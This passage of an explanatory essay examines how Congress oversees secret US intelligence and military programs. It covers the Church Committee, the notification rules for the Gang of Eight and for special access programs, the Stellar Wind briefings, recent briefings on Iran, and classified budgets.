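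In the poison case, secrecy weakened the president's control of the CIA as well as Congress's. On February 20, 1970, President Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins. But Nathan Gordon, who ran the CIA's chemistry branch, accepted the agency's 5 grams of shellfish toxin from the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick and put it in a storeroom in Washington, where it stayed for about five years. He testified to the Church Committee that nobody had told him of an instruction to destroy it. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, said that the president's order was too secret to show to lower-level CIA employees, including those who worked on biological weapons. At the Pentagon, by contrast, Edward Schantz, a scientist who worked on the same toxin, told the committee that he had seen essentially the same instruction spelled out.

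Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Even if it was, it weakens the argument that voters can control a secret program through the president alone. Mansfield had warned the senators against a "television extravaganza", and the poison hearings came close to one. Colby handed Church a pistol that fired poisoned darts almost silently, and that moment probably did more than the telegrams to make the public remember the inquiry.

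The committee also investigated plots to assassinate foreign leaders, which led Ford to ban the practice by executive order. It documented COINTELPRO, an FBI program to disrupt and discredit political groups and individuals, including Martin Luther King Jr.

### Congress's share of the blame

Church thought that the agencies' immunity from congressional oversight was a basic reason for their misdeeds. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* quotes him as saying that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog." His committee's final report blamed the failure to apply constitutional checks and balances, and its chapter on the NSA said that secrecy and a lack of congressional oversight had kept the law from catching up with the technology.

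This is fair, but it combines two different failures. The committee's account does not show that officials told Congress about MINARET, or about SHAMROCK after 1948. Better questions might not have helped much, since Snider made no progress for weeks even with a Senate mandate to look for abuses. The overseers were offered the information in the "family jewels", but three of the four declined to read it, and the fourth did not know what he was supposed to do with it. A law that requires agencies to report to Congress can help with the first failure, but it does little about legislators who do not want to know.

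Russell and his colleagues had a reason to be cautious, because Congress might leak. In 1974 Representative Michael Harrington read Colby's secret testimony about Chile, as House rules allowed, and disclosed its substance. But in two cases Congress made progress only after someone had broken the secrecy rules. Harrington's leak led to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, and the Times story in 1975 led to Snider's briefing.

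### The Pike Committee

The House set up its own inquiry in February 1975 under Nedzi, the one overseer who had read the "family jewels". Five months later it replaced his committee with another under Otis Pike of New York. Pike's committee clashed bitterly with the executive branch over documents, and its report opened with a long section on access to information, under headings such as "Delay", "Cut-off" and "Silenced witnesses". The House then voted not to release the report, but the text leaked and later appeared as a book.

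The Senate got a better result partly because of its rules. The resolution that created Church's committee let it release classified information by a majority vote of its own members, while Pike needed the consent of the whole House and did not get it. Church's committee used this power to publish the SHAMROCK findings over the president's objection. Snider, writing more than 20 years later, knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had done so. Church's more careful manner may also have helped, as his committee kept all but one of its case studies of covert operations secret at the CIA's request.

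### Did the inquiry damage the agencies?

Critics said the investigations undermined the agencies' security and credibility. They pointed to the assassination of Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Greece, outside his home on December 23, 1975. But the committee had not published Welch's name, so his death is poor evidence against it. Some critics also dismissed the Senate inquiry as a vehicle for Church's presidential campaign, which he announced in March 1976.

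The critics have a better case on the leaks and the treatment of the telegraph companies. Snider thinks the August 1975 leak came from the committee, most likely its staff. He had urged his superiors not to name the companies, arguing that they had acted out of patriotism and that exposure might discourage others from helping. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. After the names came out, a House subcommittee publicly berated the companies' executives, and a group of people sued.

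The lasting damage seems to have been smaller than Snider feared. In later government posts he saw companies continue to work with the agencies, now with written agreements and more lawyers, and he came to believe that the inquiry had made the NSA more careful about the law. Snider led part of the investigation, so he is not a neutral witness, but his report that cooperation survived is somewhat credible because he had predicted harm to the companies. His evidence does not show whether foreign sources stopped talking to the CIA, and any such loss would probably be secret.

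### Permanent committees and a court

On May 19, 1976, the Senate created a permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, and the House created its own in 1977. Congress had barely debated its atomic energy committee in 1946, but the Senate considered this one at greater length. A legislative history by the new Senate committee lists nine days of hearings in January and February 1976 alone. The Armed Services Committee, whose members had run the old system, held its own hearing six days before the vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new committees gave Congress a more structured and routine relationship with the agencies, though the laws on what officials must tell the committees came later.

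For surveillance, Congress added a check outside the legislature. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court and required the government to get warrants from that court for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The Bush administration bypassed this requirement after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

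## Who in Congress must be told about a secret program today?

Federal law requires officials to tell at least a few members of Congress about nearly every secret program. The number depends on the program's legal category, which the executive branch usually chooses. Roughly 180 of the 535 members may have access to a typical special access program (SAP) at the Pentagon, while the president may limit notice of a sensitive covert action to eight. Congress wrote most of these rules after the investigations of the 1970s, and wrote some of them after learning that an administration had acted without telling it.

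### Intelligence activities

Under the basic rule in federal law, the president must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency is still planning. That wording comes from the 1946 atomic energy law. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Intelligence activities can start without the committees' approval, however.

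Agency heads have a matching duty under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*. They must give either committee any material it requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity, and they must report significant plans and failures in writing. But they only have to do this as far as "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" allows. Almost everything an intelligence agency does involves a source or a method, so an official could use this exception to withhold a great deal.

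Congress tried to limit how far officials could stretch the law. The same body of law gives them no authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The two provisions are hard to reconcile. A 1980 congressional report accepted that officials might hold back "certain sensitive aspects" of operations in extremely rare circumstances, which suggests that this allowance covered details rather than whole programs.

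Intelligence agencies have their own version of SAPs, called controlled access programs. According to the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency must notify the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders before it creates such a program or adds a compartment to one. The director of national intelligence must brief the same people on every such program at least twice a year. Congress added these requirements only in 2022.

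### Covert action

A covert action is a government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. It can use cyber capabilities as well as agents or weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). The rules for covert action are stricter than those for other intelligence work, beginning with requirements on the president.

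The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a "finding" before a covert action. This is a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and sign the finding within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies taking part and disclose whether the government plans to use outsiders, such as a foreign government. It cannot authorize an action that would break the law or has already happened.

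The ban on retroactive findings followed the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and support for rebels in Nicaragua. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding authorizing the transfer of missiles to Iran. Several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), his CIA director reportedly agreed to notify the Senate intelligence committee in advance whenever an operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. In 1987 Reagan ordered that findings be written and never retroactive, and Congress put similar rules into law in 1991.

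The president must normally report a finding in writing to both intelligence committees after approving it and before the action begins. He may restrict the report to the Gang of Eight if he determines that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The Gang of Eight consists of the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the four party leaders of Congress. The president may also include other congressional leaders.

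A president who restricts a finding in this way must give his reasons in writing and provide a signed copy of the finding to both committee chairs. He must tell the other committee members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms. He must also notify the eight in writing of any significant change to the action. After 180 days, he must either give both full committees access to the finding or submit a new statement of reasons.

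The president can renew the restriction on who is told every 180 days, as many times as he wants, by submitting a new statement. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes this statement as going to all committee members, but the statute requires him to submit it only to the leaders who already know.

Congress created the Gang of Eight in 1980, after President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling either intelligence committee in advance. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors expected presidents to use the procedure rarely. They also expected the eight leaders, not the president, to decide when to inform the full committees, but the Congressional Research Service found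 no committee rules for doing this. In 2009 the House committee tried to give the committees, instead of the president, the power to restrict briefings. The Obama administration warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. In 2010 Congress settled for requiring written reasons and the 180-day review.

The president may also give no prior notice, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute sets no deadline. Oddly, the president must eventually tell both committees in this case, but may keep the secret among the eight leaders for years by telling them beforehand.

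### The Gang of Four

For other sensitive intelligence work, mostly programs that collect information, officials sometimes brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. These "Gang of Four" briefings are a custom with no basis in statute or committee rules. They are oral, and the Congressional Research Service found that they leave no written record or notes. The practice is older than the intelligence committees, and before 1980 it also covered covert actions, according to the service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*.

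Defenders of the practice rely on the "due regard" exception. Before becoming director of national intelligence in 2010, James Clapper told senators that the exception gave him some latitude in how to inform the committee, but not in whether to inform it. Critics reply that a procedure outside the statute is unlawful. Their argument is reasonable because Congress wrote a detailed procedure for restricting notice of covert actions and wrote none for anything else. But the committees' leaders have generally accepted the briefings, which makes the practice harder to challenge.

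The custom lacks the safeguards that apply to the Gang of Eight. The president does not have to determine that vital interests are at stake, and nobody has to write down the reasons or review them after 180 days. The executive branch can therefore tell Congress about a secret surveillance program with less paperwork than a covert operation overseas would require, even if the program collects Americans' messages. No statute appears to stop the four from telling their committee colleagues. Bayh recalled that he and Barry Goldwater, the committee's senior Republican, passed on only some of what they heard.

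### Pentagon programs

A separate law, passed in 1987, covers the Pentagon's SAPs. The U.S. Code tells the secretary of defense to report by March 1 each year to the defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and their defense appropriations subcommittees. The report must give the total request for SAPs in the president's budget. For each program it must contain:

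- a brief description and the major milestones;
- the actual cost in every past year;
- the estimated total cost, with separate estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that.

A second report, due by February 1, must justify each new SAP and identify existing programs with a similar technology or mission. An overseer could use that list to catch two services secretly paying for the same thing. The secretary must also give 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification, unless circumstances are exceptional. Since the early 1990s, the Pentagon has had to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting a new SAP. The committees do not have to approve the program, but the wait gives them time to object.

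The legal status of the two annual reports is now doubtful. Their text remains in the Code, but according to an official note, a later law ended the duty to submit them as of December 31, 2021. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) still directs officials to help report to Congress on the state of SAPs, so some reporting probably continues. The note does not mention the 30-day wait.

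The secretary may waive any part of these reports if including the information would "adversely affect the national security". He must decide case by case and give the omitted information and his justification to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The Pentagon calls a program with such a waiver a waived SAP. Only an unacknowledged SAP, whose existence is itself secret, can be waived.

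The statute allows the secretary to waive the reports but not the 30-day wait. Read literally, it still requires him to notify the defense committees before a waived program starts. Yet the Department of Defense limits access to waived programs to each committee's two senior members, its staff directors and one security manager, unless the secretary or deputy secretary approves someone else. Officials presumably treat notice to those people as notice to the committee.

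The number of senior members who must be told is also unclear. The Federation of American Scientists puts it at eight, which would fit two from each of four committees. The statute lists six bodies because it counts the two appropriations subcommittees separately from their parent committees. That makes 12 posts, though one person may hold two of them.

### Nuclear programs and other agencies

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, follows nearly identical rules under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*. The main difference is that the agency's head may waive the 30-day wait as well as the reports. A nuclear SAP could therefore begin immediately, although the agency would still have to give the senior members of the defense committees the information omitted from its reports.

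Departments outside defense and intelligence have less freedom to limit which legislators learn about their SAPs. The U.S. Code requires them to report these programs to party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund their work, and the main government oversight committee in each house. A department head may waive the reports but must then give the same committees the same information in another form. A waiver at the Pentagon, by contrast, excludes most of the legislators who would otherwise be told.

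In 2022 Congress added a rule to the U.S. Code for sensitive programs in offices that the other rules don't cover. It applies to programs "established anywhere in the Federal Government", including those set up at the president's direction. The office must notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days and brief them before it spends any money. The rule could apply to a program run from the White House, but it gives no committee a right to be told.

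### One program, counted several ways

Suppose the Pentagon develops a device called Lantern that disables foreign radar by corrupting its software. The table shows how many legislators may learn its details under different arrangements. Committee sizes change between Congresses, so the table uses round numbers of 60 members for each of the House armed services and appropriations committees, 30 for each of their Senate counterparts, and 45 for the two intelligence committees combined. Anyone who sits on two of these committees is counted twice, so the real totals would be slightly lower where memberships overlap.

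| How the government runs Lantern | Members who may know the details | Share of 535 | Staff who may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified program | About 180 | 34% | No SAP limit |
| SAP | About 180 | 34% | About 16 |
| Waived SAP | 8 to 12 | 1.5–2.2% | 12 to 18 |
| Covert action, normal notice | About 45 | 8% | No number in the statute |
| Covert action, Gang of Eight | 8 | 1.5% | None by right |
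| Covert action, no prior notice | None until later | 0% at the start | None until later |

In the first row, Lantern appears in the public budget and only its details are secret. Any member can ask about it, but the 180 members of the defense committees have the strongest claim to see the secret details.

Making Lantern a SAP leaves those 180 members eligible for access but sharply cuts the number of aides who can help them. The Department of Defense allows one aide from each party on each committee to have access to all the department's unwaived SAPs, and each party leader may nominate one more. That makes 16 aides if all six bodies use their places. Members' personal staff get no access. A member from another committee may apply for access, and the Pentagon consults the senior members of the defense committees before answering. If one of them objects, the secretary or deputy secretary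 of defense decides.

A waiver would cut the number of members told from about 180 to 12. At most six of those 12 would sit in the House, so more than 98 percent of congressional districts would have a representative who did not know about the program. The staff figure assumes two staff directors and one security manager for each body.

The last three rows apply if the president orders the CIA to use Lantern against a foreign government and plans to deny it. If Lantern only listened to the radar, it would probably count as intelligence collection, and officials might brief just the Gang of Four. All these figures are maximums, because a member with access to a program may never have asked for a briefing on it.

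### Where a program can slip through

The first weakness is in the definitions. In 2012 the FBI looked into the possible hacking of an email account belonging to David Petraeus, the director of the CIA, and found that he was having an affair. He resigned before anyone had told the intelligence committees. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, demanded to know why the FBI had not reported what she called an "operationally sensitive matter". An affair is not an intelligence activity, as the Congressional Research Service observes, but the hacking of a CIA director's email might well have endangered intelligence. Whether the FBI had a duty to report therefore depended on whether its lawyers considered the affair or the possible hacking.

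The definition of covert action has a bigger gap. It excludes "traditional" military activities and routine support for them, but the statute does not define "traditional". If soldiers used Lantern shortly before an air raid, the Pentagon could argue that it needed no presidential finding because armies have always tried to blind the enemy. An opponent could answer that corrupting software in a country at peace with the United States is not traditional. The executive branch would decide first, possibly before any legislator knew the question had come up.

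Committees can also each know only part of a program. The intelligence committees may see only those Pentagon SAPs that the secretary or deputy secretary designates as related to intelligence. If the Pentagon built Lantern as a waived SAP and the CIA then used it in a covert action, the defense committees' leaders could know about the failed tests and the Gang of Eight about the operation, but perhaps nobody in Congress would know about both.

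Congress has tried to stop agencies from moving programs out of its sight. Since December 2024, intelligence agencies have had to notify Congress before transferring a capability from a controlled access program to a Pentagon SAP or anywhere else. An agency may skip the notice to deal with an urgent counterintelligence problem or to preserve access during a reorganization. Under the U.S. Code, the agency head decides whether either exception applies.

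The most serious weakness is that the executive branch reports on itself. These notification laws set no penalty for an official who fails to report a program, although some of them bar spending on a program until Congress has been notified. At the Pentagon, a single office manages legislators' access to SAPs and keeps the records of what Congress has received. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) bars contractors from giving SAP material to a member of Congress without that office's approval. The law is less restrictive for intelligence work, where the U.S. Code prohibits secrecy agreements that bar people outside the government from disclosing information to Congress. A contractor who has worked on both kinds of program might not know which rule applies.

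### The claims about hidden UFO programs

The dispute over unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs, shows how hard it is to prove that officials have left something out. In 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that he had learned of a decades-long secret program to recover and copy craft of non-human origin, and that officials had refused him access to it. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office reported in a 2024 historical review that it had found no evidence of any such program. It concluded that the programs its witnesses had described either did not exist, were real secret programs unrelated to aliens, or traced back to a single abandoned effort.

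A member of Congress could learn little about this by asking officials. An official may truthfully say he knows of no such program either because none exists or because he has no access to it. If the program were a waived SAP, an official who knew of it could not tell an ordinary member. The eight to 12 senior members could check the waived programs but could not publish what they found, and they would have no list of programs the Pentagon had never reported.

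The office that wrote the 2024 review could search more widely than any single legislator, but it is part of the department under suspicion and cannot release the files that would prove a witness had mistaken one secret program for another. No search could completely refute the claim, although one authentic document or piece of wreckage could confirm it.

The review's explanation is still much more likely than Grusch's. His account relied heavily on what other people had told him, and nobody has publicly produced a craft. Compartments also make honest mistakes easy. But that judgment depends in large part on how improbable alien craft are. A whistleblower's claim that the Pentagon had hidden an ordinary radar jammer from Congress would be far more plausible, and legislators would have the same few ways to check it.

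## Does briefing eight leaders work as a check?

Briefing a few leaders has let Congress learn early about some secret programs, but there is little evidence that the briefings change those programs. The best-documented case is Stellar Wind, the surveillance program that President Bush authorized on October 4, 2001. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails, including those of people in the United States, without court orders, and it collected records of who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the program every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. Most of the detail comes from a 2009 joint review by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense departments, the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence director's office. The government has since declassified much of that review.

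### Who knew about Stellar Wind

The NSA told more legislators about its initial expansion of surveillance than about the larger program that followed. On September 14, 2001, its director, Michael Hayden, expanded the agency's collection under its existing powers. He briefed the House Intelligence Committee about this on October 2 and told members of the Senate committee by telephone. On October 4 Bush authorized the much larger program, and on October 5 he explicitly limited briefings to Congress, according to a blog chronology, emptywheel's *Warrantless Wiretap Memos Timeline*. Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to Hayden with her concerns on October 11. Nobody had yet briefed her on the president's program, so she was probably reacting to what she had heard on October 2.

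Hayden gave the first briefing on Stellar Wind on October 25 to the Gang of Four: Pelosi and Porter Goss from the House committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate committee. He needed White House approval to tell any other member. By January 17, 2007, he and his successor had held 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. According to the unclassified version of the inspectors' review, 17 of them took place before December 2005, when the New York Times revealed the program. They held one briefing every three months while the program was secret and more than two a month afterwards.

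Hayden told the inspectors general that he had stayed at these briefings for as long as anyone had questions, and that no one in Congress ever suggested stopping the program. The leaders may have approved of it, but they may also have had no way of finding out what was wrong with it, because the White House kept it secret from most of the people who could have told them. The NSA's inspector general learned of the program only in August 2002. Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, never got access, although Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the White House to grant it. Until 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about the program.

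For the program's first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who advised on whether it was legal. When Patrick Philbin took over this work in 2003, he noticed a serious omission. Yoo had assumed that the 1978 surveillance law did not expressly cover wartime, but one section allows wiretaps without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. Any competent committee lawyer who saw Yoo's memo could have found that section.

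The leaders were no better able to judge whether the program worked. The FBI did not measure its results statistically until early 2006, when a study of a sample of leads found that 1.2 percent had helped significantly to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. A second study, of leads from August 2004 onwards, found no such cases. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, still thought the program useful and said he would not dismiss it over its "percentage of hits". That is a reasonable position, but legislators in 2003 did not have these figures to help them assess the program.

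### Rockefeller's letter

Senator John Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand the same day. He wrote that the program raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney", according to Media Matters (2006). Since he could not consult staff or lawyers, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter and released it after the Times story (UPI, 2005). James Risen, one of the reporters who broke the story, says in a book quoted by the digital rights group EFF that there is no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

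Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said in a statement that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005).

Roberts had a point, because no statute seems to forbid leaders from telling committee colleagues what they hear in these briefings. Committee leaders have sometimes told their full committees what they heard in Gang of Four briefings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. Representative Jane Harman, who had succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat, complained in 2006 that leaders could not take notes, seek legal advice or discuss the matter with committee colleagues, but she and Rockefeller could probably have told theirs. They may have feared that the White House would tell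 them less the next time, a serious risk for leaders who depend on the executive's goodwill for information.

### The meeting of March 10, 2004

By March 2004 Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who had taken charge of the Office of Legal Counsel the previous October, had concluded that Yoo's memos did not accurately describe what the NSA was doing. Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program as it stood. The authorization was due to expire on March 11. On March 10, Bush had Cheney call the Gang of Eight to an emergency meeting in the White House Situation Room. Hayden and the CIA's director attended, but the White House invited no one from the Justice Department.

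The participants later disagreed about what happened at the briefing. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel in 2004 and attorney general by 2007, testified that its purpose was to tell the leaders about Comey's refusal. He said their "consensus" was to continue "at least for now", according to The Washington Times (2007). The New York Sun's *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program* reported that Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the former Senate Democratic leader, disputed his account. Rockefeller said he had never heard of Comey. If he was right, the White House sought the leaders' support without telling them that the acting head of the Justice Department had refused to approve the program.

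Another of the eight backed Gonzales anonymously in The New York Times' *Gonzales Denies Improper Pressure on Ashcroft* (2007), and said the group had thought emergency legislation would risk revealing secrets. Pelosi's spokesman did not dispute that most of those present had wanted the program to continue. Perhaps the majority agreed, a few objected, and Gonzales called the result a consensus.

Whether the leaders approved the program is hard to settle because the two sides have no agreed record of the meeting. Gonzales wrote notes on it at Bush's direction, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Office of the Attorney General*, which investigated him for mishandling the notes. The New York Sun reported that much of their content concerned the lawmakers' reactions. But Gonzales was not neutral, because he certified the program himself the next morning, in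 place of the Justice Department, and it helped him if Congress had agreed. Voters cannot find out whether a leader such as Pelosi approved the program when officials can claim she did and she can deny it.

Gonzales also told the Senate that the dispute with Comey was about "other intelligence activities", not the surveillance that Bush had publicly confirmed. Harman objected that there was only one program, with different parts. When senators pressed him, Gonzales (2007) replied by letter that he could not explain fully without revealing classified information. The legislators best able to correct him were bound by the same secrecy. The inspectors general later concluded that he had not meant to mislead Congress, but that his testimony was inaccurate and had misled people who were not familiar with the program.

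Executive branch officials did change the program. After Bush renewed it on March 11 without the Justice Department's approval, Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a resignation letter. Bush then modified the authorization twice. Between July 2004 and January 2007, the NSA brought its collection under surveillance court orders in stages. Comey's group had advantages that the eight leaders lacked. They had read the legal memos and could compare them with what the NSA was doing, and the president could not easily survive their resignations.

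### Was it lawful to tell so few?

The Gang of Eight procedure covers only covert action, and the NSA's Stellar Wind program looked like intelligence collection. If it was, the Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006, limiting notice to the eight leaders appeared to be inconsistent with the law.

Bush had already said in a December 2005 radio address that leaders in Congress had been briefed on the program "more than a dozen times" (the White House published the text). This is consistent with the inspectors' count of 17, but it does not answer the objection about who received the briefings. The administration's better argument was the "due regard" exception for sources and methods. That exception might justify withholding a telephone company's name from the committees, but it is a weak reason to hide a whole program from them for four years, since they handle other sources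 and methods every week.

Comey raised a similar concern inside the government in March 2004, when he warned the White House of "serious issues" about notifying Congress, particularly because the president was relying on his own authority to override an act of Congress. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, complained publicly in a June 2006 letter to Cheney. He wrote that the administration's position "denigrates the constitutional authority and responsibility of the Congress" and said he wanted to establish a public record (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006). Specter could complain publicly, as Rockefeller could not in 2003, only because someone had told the Times about the program.

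### When the leaders hear nothing, and when they object

The eight leaders cannot check a program that officials keep from them. In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, told the intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that the agency had concealed from Congress since 2001. He had learned of it only the day before, and had ended it. According to press reports, the CIA had planned to send small teams to kill leaders of al-Qaeda. Defenders of the agency said there had been nothing to report because the plan never became operational. But agencies must also inform the committees of significant activities they are still planning, so that defense holds only if the plan was too tentative to count as significant. The agency made that judgment alone for almost eight years.

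At least one leader's private objection reportedly made a difference. In 2004 Time magazine, citing unnamed officials, reported that Pelosi had protested to the White House about a secret plan to influence the coming elections in Iraq, and that the administration had scaled the plan back. Other successful objections may well have stayed secret, so the small number of reported cases does not prove that objections rarely work.

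The leaders have little formal power to back up an objection. When Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, Senator Howard Baker secured a provision stating that Congress does not have to approve a covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CIA can usually start one with money from a contingency reserve that Congress has already funded. It must ask Congress to refill the reserve each year, and the leaders could urge their committees to refuse. But they would first have to tell those committees about the operation, which might be over by then.

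### Iran and Venezuela

The Trump administration has also used the Gang of Eight to give notice of military operations that it does not intend to deny, which the covert action law does not govern. Before American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration told the Republican leaders, but the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees said they had received no advance notice. In January 2026 it briefed the eight on its operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only after the event, according to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*

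The administration gave more notice before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on the Tuesday before the attack, according to KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). Shortly before the strikes, he called the eight leaders and reached seven. The Armed Services Committees, which oversee the forces that carried out the attack, learned of it after it had begun.

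Four days was enough time for a leader to object, but there is no public sign that an objection changed the plan. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, condemned the attack once it was public. Chuck Schumer, also one of the eight, said the administration had not given Congress critical details about the threat. Rick Crawford, who chaired the House committee, was confident the operation would succeed. Voters could at least compare these statements within hours, whereas with Stellar Wind they had to wait four years.

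Notifying eight leaders also cannot replace Congress's consent to a war. In May Trump told Congress that the legal deadline for approving the war did not apply because hostilities had "terminated" (PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). In July he told lawmakers that military action had restarted the previous week (CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). Members were then debating resolutions to halt the war (Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran*, 2026), which they could do because the war was public.

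### The case for telling only a few

Supporters of narrow briefings mainly fear leaks, and they have good reason to when an operation is small and short. Suppose that 100 officials know about a raid, and that a legislator is five times as likely to leak as an official. Telling all 45 or so members of the intelligence committees, instead of eight leaders, would more than double the risk of a leak. If 1,000 officials know about a surveillance program, the same change would raise the risk by only about 18 percent.

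Stellar Wind was much more like the second example. The FBI sent leads from it to field offices around the country, though it disguised their source. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress revised the covert action rules in 1991, it said that presidents should limit notice to the Gang of Eight only when knowledge of a covert action had to be restricted to as few people as possible. Congress also said it expected the executive branch to restrict its own access in the same way.

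The best-known source of the leak, Thomas Tamm, also worked in the executive branch, as a lawyer in the Justice Department's intelligence office. He told Newsweek in 2008 that he had contacted the Times. According to the inspectors general, the head of that office had to ask his lawyers to change their court applications without telling them why, and he reassigned some cases that made lawyers uncomfortable. Extreme secrecy may therefore have made people in the office more suspicious.

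The need for speed is a good reason to brief only eight leaders about a hostage rescue, when there may be no time to assemble two committees, but not about a program that the president renewed at least 30 times. Hayden briefed the House committee on sensitive NSA work three weeks after the September 11 attacks, even though he expected more attacks at any moment.

The argument from candor is harder to test. Officials may well speak more freely to four or eight experienced people than to a committee of 20, and Congress hoped in 1980 that such talks would let its leaders "share the President's burden". Hayden's long question-and-answer sessions are consistent with this. But the leaders could not tell whether he was being candid unless they also heard from people who disagreed with him, such as several Justice Department officials in March 2004.

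## Can Congress control a secret program through its budget?

In principle, Congress can stop any secret program by refusing to pay for it, because the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated. A majority in either house can use this power, but the eight leaders who are told about a covert action cannot use it alone. It is probably the strongest power legislators have over a program they are not allowed to discuss. But it works only if they know which money funds the program and the program's managers need more of it.

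### How the money reaches a secret program

Each year the president sends Congress a published budget and a set of classified documents that explain its secret parts. The published defense budget includes most of the secret money, but under titles that reveal little about what it buys. Tens of billions of dollars in the Air Force's accounts, for example, go to other agencies. A 1949 law lets the CIA receive money from other departments despite the usual limits on such transfers, and lets its director account for confidential spending by signing a certificate.

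Congress passes an authorization act to permit a program and usually limit its cost, and an appropriations act to provide the money. For intelligence programs, the authorized amounts appear in a secret table, the classified schedule of authorizations. The public may not read the schedule for fiscal year 2027, but it has "the legal status of public law", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee put the schedule in the secret part of its report, called the classified annex. Committees also use these annexes to tell agencies how to spend the money.

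The appropriations committees and the president receive the annex, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. House members have a similar right to read their own committee's annex, but most have not used it. In 2006 the Boston Globe reported that nearly all House members had chosen not to read that year's classified intelligence bill before voting on it. Their reluctance is understandable because they have to read the annex in a secure room without their usual staff, they cannot mention what they find in open debate, and voters are unlikely to ask about it. Most members therefore vote for figures they have not seen because they trust the colleagues who wrote them.

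### What voters can see

Voters can see little more than the totals of the intelligence budget. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. That program covers the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that collect intelligence for policymakers. A separate Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, received $30.9 billion. Together they total $109 billion, about 6 percent less than the $115.5 billion the administration requested, but the public cannot tell whether Congress canceled a failing satellite or reduced travel budgets across the agencies. A secret bomber would not appear in either total, because it is not an intelligence program.

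The Pentagon asked for $50 billion for military intelligence in fiscal 2027, about 62 percent more than it had just received. Its public explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*, was that the figure fits the secretary's strategic priorities.

In 2007, Congress required publication of the larger of the two intelligence budget totals, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended, according to the *IC Budget* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Pentagon publishes the military total voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The best public view of the details came in August 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of a $52.6 billion intelligence budget request leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The request included $14.7 billion for the CIA.

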